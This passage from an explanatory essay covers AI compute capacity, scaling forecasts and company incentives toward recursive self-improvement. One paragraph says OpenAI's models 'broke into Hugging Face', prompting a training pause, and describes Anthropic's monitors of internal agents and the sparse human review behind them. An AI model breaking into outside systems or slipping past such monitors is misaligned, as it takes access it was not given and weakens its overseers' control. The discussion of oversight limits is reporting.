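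$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.2}{2 \times 100 \times 10^{9}} = 10^8 \text{ tokens per second.}$$

At 50 tokens a second each, which is much faster than people read, that is enough for 2 million copies, or 20 per chip.

The real number is lower because of memory limits. To produce each token, the chips read the model's parameters from memory. One reading can serve many copies, but the chips must also store a separate record of each copy's task and reread it for every new token. In a model built like the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, this record takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for a task of 100,000 tokens. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. After loading a 100-gigabyte model, they have room for the records of 16 copies, compared with the 160 copies in the first calculation.

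Bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, sets a second limit. Eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes a second, enough to read the model and all 16 records just over 40 times. Each full read produces one token per copy, so each copy writes just over 40 tokens a second. At this rate, 100,000 chips can run about 200,000 copies on long tasks, a tenth of the first estimate, while using less than 2 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed. The reduction is often smaller, because short conversations need far less memory and newer designs compress the record. But many models must hold several times more parameters in memory than they use for any one token. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026.

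Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day in about September 2025, enough to run 4.4 million copies at 50 tokens a second each. It assumes that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference, working at 5 to 30 per cent of peak speed, and combines the result with a separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages. These figures imply about 460 tokens a second per chip, less than half the 1,000 in the worked example.

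Estimating how many human workers these copies equal is harder. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could produce as many tokens as 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for a human brain gives about 100,000 workers. These estimates apply only to tasks that the AI can already do.

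The hardware needed to train a model is enough to run many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as inference. If a cluster trains a model on $D$ tokens in $T$ seconds and then runs it equally efficiently, it produces about $3D/T$ tokens a second, whatever the model's size. For example, a cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could then run about 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, though memory limits would reduce this number.

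Forecasts go much higher. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" once AI reaches human level. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its compute to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. This projection relies on large efficiency gains that nobody has yet demonstrated.

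### The largest sites and their owners

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with 1,037 megawatts available for computing hardware. Colossus 2, built by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch infers these figures from evidence such as satellite images of cooling equipment, and about a fifth of its estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The record for a single site's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Operators can divide a site's capacity among customers and jobs, so one training run may not get all of it.

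Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Main source of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
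| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. SpaceX even leases capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. A few companies therefore own the frontier hardware, and they often run other companies' models on it.

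The world's AI hardware is less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that much of the compute outside these labs runs smaller developers' language models, models anyone can download, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. It also warns that OpenAI and Anthropic could take a much larger share within a few years.

### Customers and research

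OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between customers and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Research here includes training, though in 2024 most research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The smaller share did not reduce the compute available for research, because OpenAI's total capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.74 million during 2025. If research had half of that capacity by December, it had more than twice the company's entire capacity a year earlier.

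Running copies for research takes compute away from other work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI research is already limited by how many experiments a company can run, so a company should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of its best people. Otherwise, the chips would be better used for experiments. This is persuasive if ideas are plentiful, but less so if the copies also write code or find ways to run the experiments with less compute. The AI 2027 forecast assumes that a leading company will eventually use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments and 20 per cent to generate training data, with smaller shares for training runs and customers.

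Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each agent needed as much hardware as a copy in the long-task calculation above, together they would occupy about 15,000 H100s, little more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Their share may be much larger, because Anthropic's models may need more memory and the agents can launch experiments that use many more chips.

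Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of this internal use rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Since April, it has exceeded Anthropic's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic published the figures in a filing for investors and calculated the value at the prices it charges customers, which may be well above its costs. Even so, the figures show that some inference is now research, so the split between customers and research no longer matches the split between inference and training.

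Governments might also try to influence the division. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes setting risk thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff towards serving customers or making the research safer.

### What the copies can do together

The commercial cloud now supplies much of what Good's loop would need. The same companies have the models, the chips to run many copies, and the clusters to train and test a successor. Nobody had to build a special machine for a mind, so Sterling's distinction gives little reassurance about the loop. It is a somewhat stronger objection to Vinge's idea of a network that "wakes up", because thousands of copies with separate records are more like a workforce than a single mind. Good's loop doesn't need a single mind, though, since a team of engineers can design a better machine.

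A workforce has to coordinate, and this limits how much extra copies help. Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, says that if a fraction $p$ of a job can be shared among $N$ workers and the rest cannot, the job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

If 90 per cent of a job can be shared among copies of a model, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, but 30,000 copies finish it just under ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes just as long. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic.

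Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Inc. Russia, reporting on the study, adds that agents spent 80 per cent of session time waiting for a person to reply. The share of sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Employees also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, though hiring explains some of that.

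These delays arise because people still direct and check the work. Copies can coordinate with less human help. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that shared findings through a common forum while working on a safety problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If agents did more of the checking, the delays would shrink, but people would have less control over the work.

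For now, the owners can stop the machines. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face. If a company rents its hardware, the provider could also cut it off. According to Mint, an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action by the internal agents before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but people see only about 50 of them, so human control depends heavily on other software noticing the right cases. Switching off a data centre stops only the copies of a model running there. If someone steals or publishes the model's file, it can run on any suitable hardware, and most of the world's AI chips are outside the leading developers' control.

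## How far computing can grow: forecasts and physical limits

Forecasters of computing usually start by assuming that each input will keep growing at its past rate. They then ask whether the things it depends on, such as electricity supply or chip production, could grow enough to support it. The constraint that allows the smallest training run sets the limit. These forecasts estimate what is possible, and developers may choose to build less.

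The best-known example is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024. The largest training runs then used about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and had been growing fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would give $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The study then estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

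| Constraint | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power from sites across the United States | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chip production | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Delays inside the training run | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would likely be the first constraint and chips the second. Its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects about half as much, $10^{29}$ FLOP. It finds no technical obstacle that clearly rules this out and treats investment as the largest uncertainty, because the hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

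### Electricity

The power needed for training can grow much more slowly than the compute. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, to just under 6 gigawatts.

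The assumption about longer runs now looks doubtful. A developer who trains for too long risks losing to a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms. According to Epoch AI, frontier runs seem to have settled at around two months. Without longer runs, the same calculation gives about 17 gigawatts for the 2024 projection and 8 gigawatts for the smaller 2025 projection. The 2025 study also extrapolates power use directly, with growth of 2.1 times a year, and gets about 10 gigawatts.

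The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so total supply is less of a problem than getting enough power to one site on time. Existing plants have mostly committed their output under long contracts, and the most recent American plants above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. Connecting a data centre directly to a plant can also cause disputes. Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data centre, and two utilities objected that this would let it avoid its share of the grid's costs. Federal regulators rejected an expansion of the arrangement in November 2024. Around that time, the head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, said that sites for 1-gigawatt data centres existed but that a 5-gigawatt site would be hard to find.

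Construction has gone faster than this might suggest. The largest site passed 1 gigawatt in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If the doubling continued, one site would reach 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028 and 10 in the second half of 2029. That projection is uncertain because it rests on only two and a half years of data, and a 10-gigawatt campus would use more power than almost any single plant generates.

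A developer can also spread a training run across several sites. Epoch AI expected American data-centre capacity to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to ordinary services and 30 to AI. If one company had a third of the AI share and used 80 per cent of that for training, it would have about 8 gigawatts for a single run. This estimate is sensitive to growth rates, and the full range is 2 to 45 gigawatts. Companies that cannot wait for a grid connection can install gas generators, or solar panels with batteries. Epoch AI estimated that power infrastructure would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips, so a determined buyer could pay for it but would need to plan three to five years ahead.

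Global forecasts are less dramatic. In 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030, which is growth of 15 per cent a year. Epoch AI calculates that AI's consumption would reach 640 terawatt-hours by 2030 if it doubled every year. This would fit the IEA's total only if everything else in data centres used less electricity than it does now. If AI's consumption instead grew by a factor of 1.6 each year, it would reach about 320 terawatt-hours, which fits more easily. The fastest AI forecasts therefore assume more electricity use than the main official projection, although 640 terawatt-hours would still be only 2.4 per cent of world electricity demand.

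### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data fast enough for its calculations. Manufacturers mount both on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. In 2024 packaging and HBM limited production much more than the supply of processors did. Two million of Nvidia's H100 chips would have used only about 5 per cent of the output of the relevant production process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. But at the end of 2023 TSMC could package only about 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month. It planned to more than double that within a year and then increase it by 60 per cent a year through 2026.

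A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one developer can obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million. Epoch AI expected the number of chips produced to rise by 30 to 100 per cent a year and each new chip to be 44 per cent faster than the previous year's. Together, these rates imply that new computing capacity grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. The measured factor since 2024 is about 2.5, in the upper half of that range.

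Sales of AI chips have also grown quickly. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Memory is harder to expand. Output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose two- to threefold in 2024, but much of the increase came from factories that switched from making ordinary memory, so memory for data centres now competes with memory for phones and personal computers for the same production lines. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three big memory makers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers in order to supply larger customers. In 2024 one analyst firm forecast that HBM volume would grow 45 per cent a year until 2028. If that is right, memory will grow much more slowly than arithmetic speed,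 which will hold back inference more than training. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for inference, measured in tokens, was already growing much faster than supply.

### Training data

A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens of data per model parameter. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which by this rule is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, that training run would use about $8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, which is less than the 2030 projection. The best-documented training sets of the time had about 15 trillion tokens, and the 2025 study suggests that developers could exhaust public human-written text before 2027.

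Pictures and video could add as much again. The internet holds perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, or more than 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens for each image or second. The figure of 22 is a guess about how compactly future models will encode images, and it is unclear how much training on video improves a model's reasoning. Because of these uncertainties, the table's range for data spans a factor of more than 1,000.

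Models can also generate their own training material. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, because the developer can produce many attempts and keep the correct ones. Epoch AI reports that tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems led to trillions of tokens of generated data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. An earlier estimate is that generating data this way would roughly double the compute needed for a training run. Models trained on their own output also risk model collapse, in which they get worse or stop improving. It is still uncertain whether generated data can replace human-written data in fields where answers are hard to check.

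### Delay inside a training run

More chips cannot speed up every part of training, because some steps must happen in order. Each layer of a model uses the output of the layer before it, and each batch of data can be processed only after the update from the previous batch. A larger batch size reduces the number of updates, but beyond a certain point, increasing it further adds little to what the model learns.

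Training a model with 700 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of 60 million tokens, would take about 230 million updates. Finishing in nine months would allow only a tenth of a second per update. Epoch AI estimated that latency, the communication and start-up delays on current chips, adds up to at least 120 microseconds per layer, so the model could have at most about 850 layers even if the arithmetic took no time. This run would use $6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, hundreds of times the projection for 2030. Slower links between servers lower the limit roughly tenfold, while better network layouts would raise it. Latency is therefore a distant constraint, but buying more hardware would not remove it.

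### The projections against 2026

Grok 4, released in July 2025, was ahead of the trend that the 2024 study extrapolated. It used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, compared with the roughly $2 \times 10^{26}$ expected from fourfold annual growth. But Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026, and the trend reaches about $1.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by the end of that year. Public evidence doesn't show whether developers have built larger models without disclosing the compute or the growth of single runs has slowed. If Grok 4 is in fact still the largest run at the end of 2026, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of 2030.

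The hardware has kept up. The largest site in May 2026 had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, which could perform about $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days at 35 per cent of peak speed. Epoch AI lists plans for Hyperion, a Meta site in Louisiana, to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. Meeting that date would require the capacity of the largest site to double about every eight months, only slightly slower than the recent pace. If growth continued at that rate, a single site would have the equivalent of 20 million H100s in 2029, enough for the projected run. However, plans for 2028 are much weaker evidence than buildings that satellites can photograph.

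### Whether more compute will keep paying off

Even if developers obtain the hardware, it may improve their models less than it used to. Since 2024 they have relied increasingly on two newer ways of using compute. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In inference scaling, the trained model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the returns to both using charts OpenAI had published for its o1 model.

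On a mathematics competition test, using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning (RL) raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a roughly constant number of points, and RL gains about half as many as inference. A developer would therefore need about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

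Scaling up RL was nonetheless worthwhile at first, because RL began as a tiny part of training. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase takes RL from 1 to 10 per cent of the compute used in the earlier stage of training, and total training compute rises by only 9 per cent. A chart from xAI suggests that for Grok 4 the two stages already used about equal compute. From there, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from inference, which costs money each time someone uses the model. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion from February 2026, he guessed that the boost AI progress gets from scaling would roughly halve, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He allows that a new way of using compute could restart the growth.

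Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the burden is temporary, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025 one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed 5 million, which made the result about three times cheaper despite a higher price per token. At the fastest of these rates, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it could cost $500 two years later. The reply also points out that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts that lacked absolute numbers. In another experiment, at much smaller scale, a better RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one.

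Falling prices address the worry about customers better than the worry about the frontier, because they apply to what models could already do last year. A company that uses AI to build better AI wants the newest model and has to pay the newest model's price. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined costs at the frontier using data from METR, which measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that they complete at a given success rate. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a task twice as long should cost about twice as much for both the person and the machine, so only a rise in the machine's cost relative to the person's counts as inference scaling. By that measure, successive models had not become more expensive at their own time horizons. Time horizons still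 doubled about every three months when Redwood Research capped AI spending at one thirty-second of the human cost.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord had found moderate evidence in similar data that hourly costs were rising. Redwood Research's test comes closer to the economic question, but it covers tasks that a program can score. RL works best on such tasks, as Ord pointed out in the discussion, so progress on them may overstate progress elsewhere. His arithmetic about the rising cost of RL holds whatever the exact slope. His forecast of a slowdown mostly concerns 2027 and later, so continued progress in 2026 does not refute it.

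### Slower growth and the end of growth

A shortage of power, chips or memory slows growth without stopping it, because suppliers keep adding capacity. The supply of human-written text can run out, but that would stop growth only if nothing else could replace it. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that growth in training compute will become three to four times slower after 2027–2029, but not stop, so an advance that recently took six years could take 20 to 25. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would then grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year, about what better chips provide by themselves.

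Growth in the size of training runs must eventually slow, because it is outpacing growth in the supply of chips. The computing power used in a single frontier run has been growing 4 to 5 times a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. This was possible because a frontier run in 2025 used only about 2.5 per cent of the stock. If both rates continue, one run would occupy a quarter of the world's AI chips by about the start of 2029 and all of them by early 2031. After that, runs could grow no faster than the stock. Electricity sets a later limit. If a frontier run drew 10 gigawatts in 2030 and that demand grew 2.1 times a year, a single run would need the world's entire electricity supply before 2039.

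If a singularity depends on more hardware, the effect of slower hardware growth depends on how the term is defined. An economic singularity needs growth that keeps accelerating, so if computing drives that growth, a cap on how fast suppliers can build would prevent it for as long as the cap lasted. Vinge's singularity needs only enough computing to pass some threshold, so slower growth would only delay it. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, developers would reach the threshold in three years. If growth in physical compute slowed to 1.5-fold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would need 4.6 years. The delay would be longer if part of the algorithmic gain depends on growing compute budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest.

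Good's loop could in principle run on existing chips, which would remain available even if electrical transformers or memory ran short. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms would cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if investment in hardware stopped growing. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Hardware limits are therefore a much weaker objection to a claim about software, though AI research still needs computers for experiments. Training time also limits the loop's speed. If each successor takes two months to train, the loop can complete only six generations a year, however good the machines are at design. To go faster, they would have to shorten training or improve a model without starting again.

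### Physical ceilings

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. An H100 that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second on 700 watts uses $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for each, about 240 million times as much. The comparison flatters the room for improvement, because a single operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the gap shrinks to a factor of 240,000. A computer that never erased information could in theory go below Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a competitive one.

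Conventional silicon will reach its own limit much sooner. To switch reliably, its transistors need far more than the minimum energy, and charging the wires between them takes energy too. Epoch AI cites a 2023 theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement in energy efficiency. The efficiency of AI chips has improved about 28 per cent a year since 2010, and at that rate a 50-fold gain would take 16 years. Practical problems could end the trend earlier, as leakage current ended Dennard scaling.

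The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate, it is about 35 times as energy-efficient as an H100. Silicon might still reach that efficiency. If chips became 50 times as efficient as the H100, and cooling and networking improved to match, a 10-gigawatt site would have the raw processing speed of nearly 300 million brains.

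## Whether companies have a reason to build it

Forecasts of hardware growth assume that somebody will keep paying for it. Sterling doubted that anybody would pay for a singularity, writing in a 2013 essay for Edge that it "has no business model". He had used the line in a 2004 talk, where, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary (2004), he compared the singularity to an idea from the dot-com bubble, when investors backed internet companies that had no way of making money.

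He was right that a singularity is not something a company could sell. But a company could help cause one while selling something else.

### From useful software to automated research

A company might want to build useful AI that customers will pay for because it writes software or handles paperwork. It might want AI that automates AI research, so that it can build its next model sooner. It might also want a singularity, but it can pursue the first two goals without caring about that one.

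In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam expected plenty of demand for useful AI, such as a secretary that could carry out complex instructions, but thought very little work on "strong AI" was happening because incentives were lacking. His reasons mostly concern sentience, and whether anyone would pay for that is a separate question. He overlooked that AI developers are also customers for useful AI. A program that can write and test software for a bank can do the same for the company that made it, and much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments. Anthropic already values its own use of its models at more than it spends on staff, excluding pay in shares.

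Faster research also brings in money directly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its most recently reported quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that earns most of its revenue from new models has a strong reason to release them more often, and so to automate the work of producing them.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's share prospectus makes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of its business plan. Mowshowitz writes that the company also tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. These claims are a commentator's paraphrase of the prospectus. OpenAI has a similar goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

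Companies therefore have a reason to build Good's loop, because they can profit from each round of improvement, but this does not mean the improvement would keep accelerating.

### Why investors might ignore a catastrophe

In 2012 the economist James Miller described how ordinary investors could end up funding a project that might destroy the world. Miller, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, considers a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In an interview with Muehlhauser, in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, he explained the argument using three possible outcomes:

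- **Unsuccessful:** the company fails and its investors lose money.
- **Riches:** the company succeeds and its investors become enormously wealthy.
- **Foom:** the AGI quickly destroys the value of money, by ending scarcity, creating a strange world without money, or killing everyone.

Someone who cares only about financial returns can ignore Foom, because no other investment would do any better in that case. Miller compares this to betting everything you own that an asteroid will miss the Earth. If it hits, you will not miss the money. The investor therefore averages only over the outcomes in which money still matters:

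$$E = \frac{p_R}{p_R + p_U} \times V$$

Here $E$ is the expected payoff, $p_R$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of Riches and Unsuccessful, and $V$ is what Riches would pay.

As an invented example, suppose Riches would pay $8 for every dollar invested. A cautious plan with a 10 per cent chance of Riches and a 90 per cent chance of ordinary failure is worth 80 cents on the dollar, so investors refuse it. A reckless plan has the same 10 per cent chance of Riches, a 40 per cent chance of ordinary failure and a 50 per cent chance of Foom. If investors ignore Foom, they put the chance of Riches at 10 in 50 and value the plan at $1.60 on the dollar, so they accept it even though it is no more likely to make them rich.

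Muehlhauser objected that investors also want to stay alive, so they could refuse to fund such a project. Miller replied with a story about a mine full of precious metal where the miners might wake a monster. Each investor should consider how much their own refusal would lower the chance of disaster, which is usually close to zero because someone else would fund the mine or another company would dig. Economists would call preventing the disaster a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid, so private firms supply too little of it. Hanson, in *Miller's Singularity Rising*, counts this argument among Miller's own contributions.

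This reasoning works best for small shareholders. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also supply its computers, so their refusal would matter. The blog Bayesian Investor doubted that small investors would have any influence, because they rarely understand a software project well enough to tell an AGI that would rapidly improve itself ("go Foom") from one that would merely make some people rich.

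Investors have at least been warned. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must file before selling shares to the American public, dates from 26 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company describes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI that people misuse or give too much autonomy. Some investors still valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. They may have reasoned as Miller predicted or thought the risk was tiny, but the valuation alone doesn't show which.

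Miller also thought that incentives might lead a company to deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for "friendly" AGI, meaning AGI that does what is good for people. There is no public evidence that any company has done this. A system that deceives its users or attacks other companies is hard to sell, and Miller noted that a company might adopt such a framework if it made failure less likely. His more modest claim, that investors give too little weight to catastrophe, is easier to believe.

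### One company or a whole industry

Robin Hanson, another economist, objected to Miller's assumptions in a comment printed with Miller's chapter. Miller had imagined one public company that develops the entire system and succeeds so fast that nobody else can react. Hanson expected an industry in which each firm competes with several others to make a small part of the product and improves that part gradually. He compared the lone inventor of a superintelligence to a James Bond villain whose few henchmen on a private island somehow build better weapons than all the world's arms makers.

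Miller conceded that the history of technology supports Hanson, and that his own analysis is worthless if Foom is unlikely enough. He still thought there was a significant chance that an AGI able to edit and test its own code would go from human-level to vastly greater intelligence within days.

So far, the industry looks like the one Hanson described. Different companies make the chips, the memory and the models, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. Models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. No company is close to transforming the world suddenly, though one could still pull away later if it automates its research first.

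Hanson also expected private companies to take on ambitious AI projects more readily than public ones. Most private companies have a controlling shareholder, who would consider the possibility that money becomes worthless. Hanson was half right, since OpenAI and Anthropic built their models as private companies, but Google is public, and public companies pay for most of the data centres. Controlling owners haven't stopped the work. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Anthropic discusses catastrophe openly, yet it will not slow down unless its rivals do. Large owners, like small ones, appear willing to invest in Miller's mine.

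Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards AGI, argued that corporations would act to prevent a singularity. An established company has a reason to do so, because its customers, patents and property are worth something only while the present economy lasts. According to Hanson, Miller pointed out that development might also slow just before an expected explosion if investors thought that everyone else would gain or lose as much as they would. They would have little reason to invest, since shares would be no use to them if everyone were rich or dead.

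To prevent a singularity, corporations would have to see it coming and be able to stop their rivals. Google's recent behaviour suggests that even a very profitable company will not hold back a technology that threatens its main business. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model is taking users away from ordinary search. Annual growth in search revenue fell from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 per cent in the third. People who saw an AI summary clicked a link on only 8 per cent of visits. Google's parent company, Alphabet, nevertheless more than doubled its capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. If Google had withheld the summaries, its users could have got them from a competitor. Goertzel's argument might become stronger if a singularity were plainly imminent, but companies would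 still need a way to restrain one another.

### What autonomous agents might be worth

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much an economy could gain by letting AI work independently. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and can be copied. Output in Agent World is

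$$Y = K^{\alpha}\,[A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})]^{1-\alpha}$$

where $K$ is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, $\alpha$ is capital's share of output, $A$ is the level of technology, $L_H$ is the number of human workers and $L_{AI}$ the number of agents. Each agent does the work of $\omega$ people, which Sytsma sets somewhere between 1 and 10. In Tool World $L_{AI}$ is zero, so growth depends on the human population and the pace of its research. In Agent World, buying more computers creates more workers, and some of them do research that raises $A$.

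Sytsma ran the model many times from 2025 to 2045 with different assumptions. Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, but the median gap was 2.6 points, because a few runs with explosive growth raised the average. A steady gap of 2.6 points would make Agent World's economy about two-thirds larger after 20 years. In the report's averages it is between three and nearly four times as large, probably in large part because of the extreme runs. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of runs, because the agents were inefficient and short of compute.

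These figures are an upper bound because Sytsma assumes that the safety problems have been solved, that the transition causes no disruption, and that agents can substitute perfectly for workers. He also assumes a take-off in which, after a year chosen between 2026 and 2030, agents can multiply faster than the hardware they run on. The results can therefore show how valuable a take-off might be, but not that one will happen.

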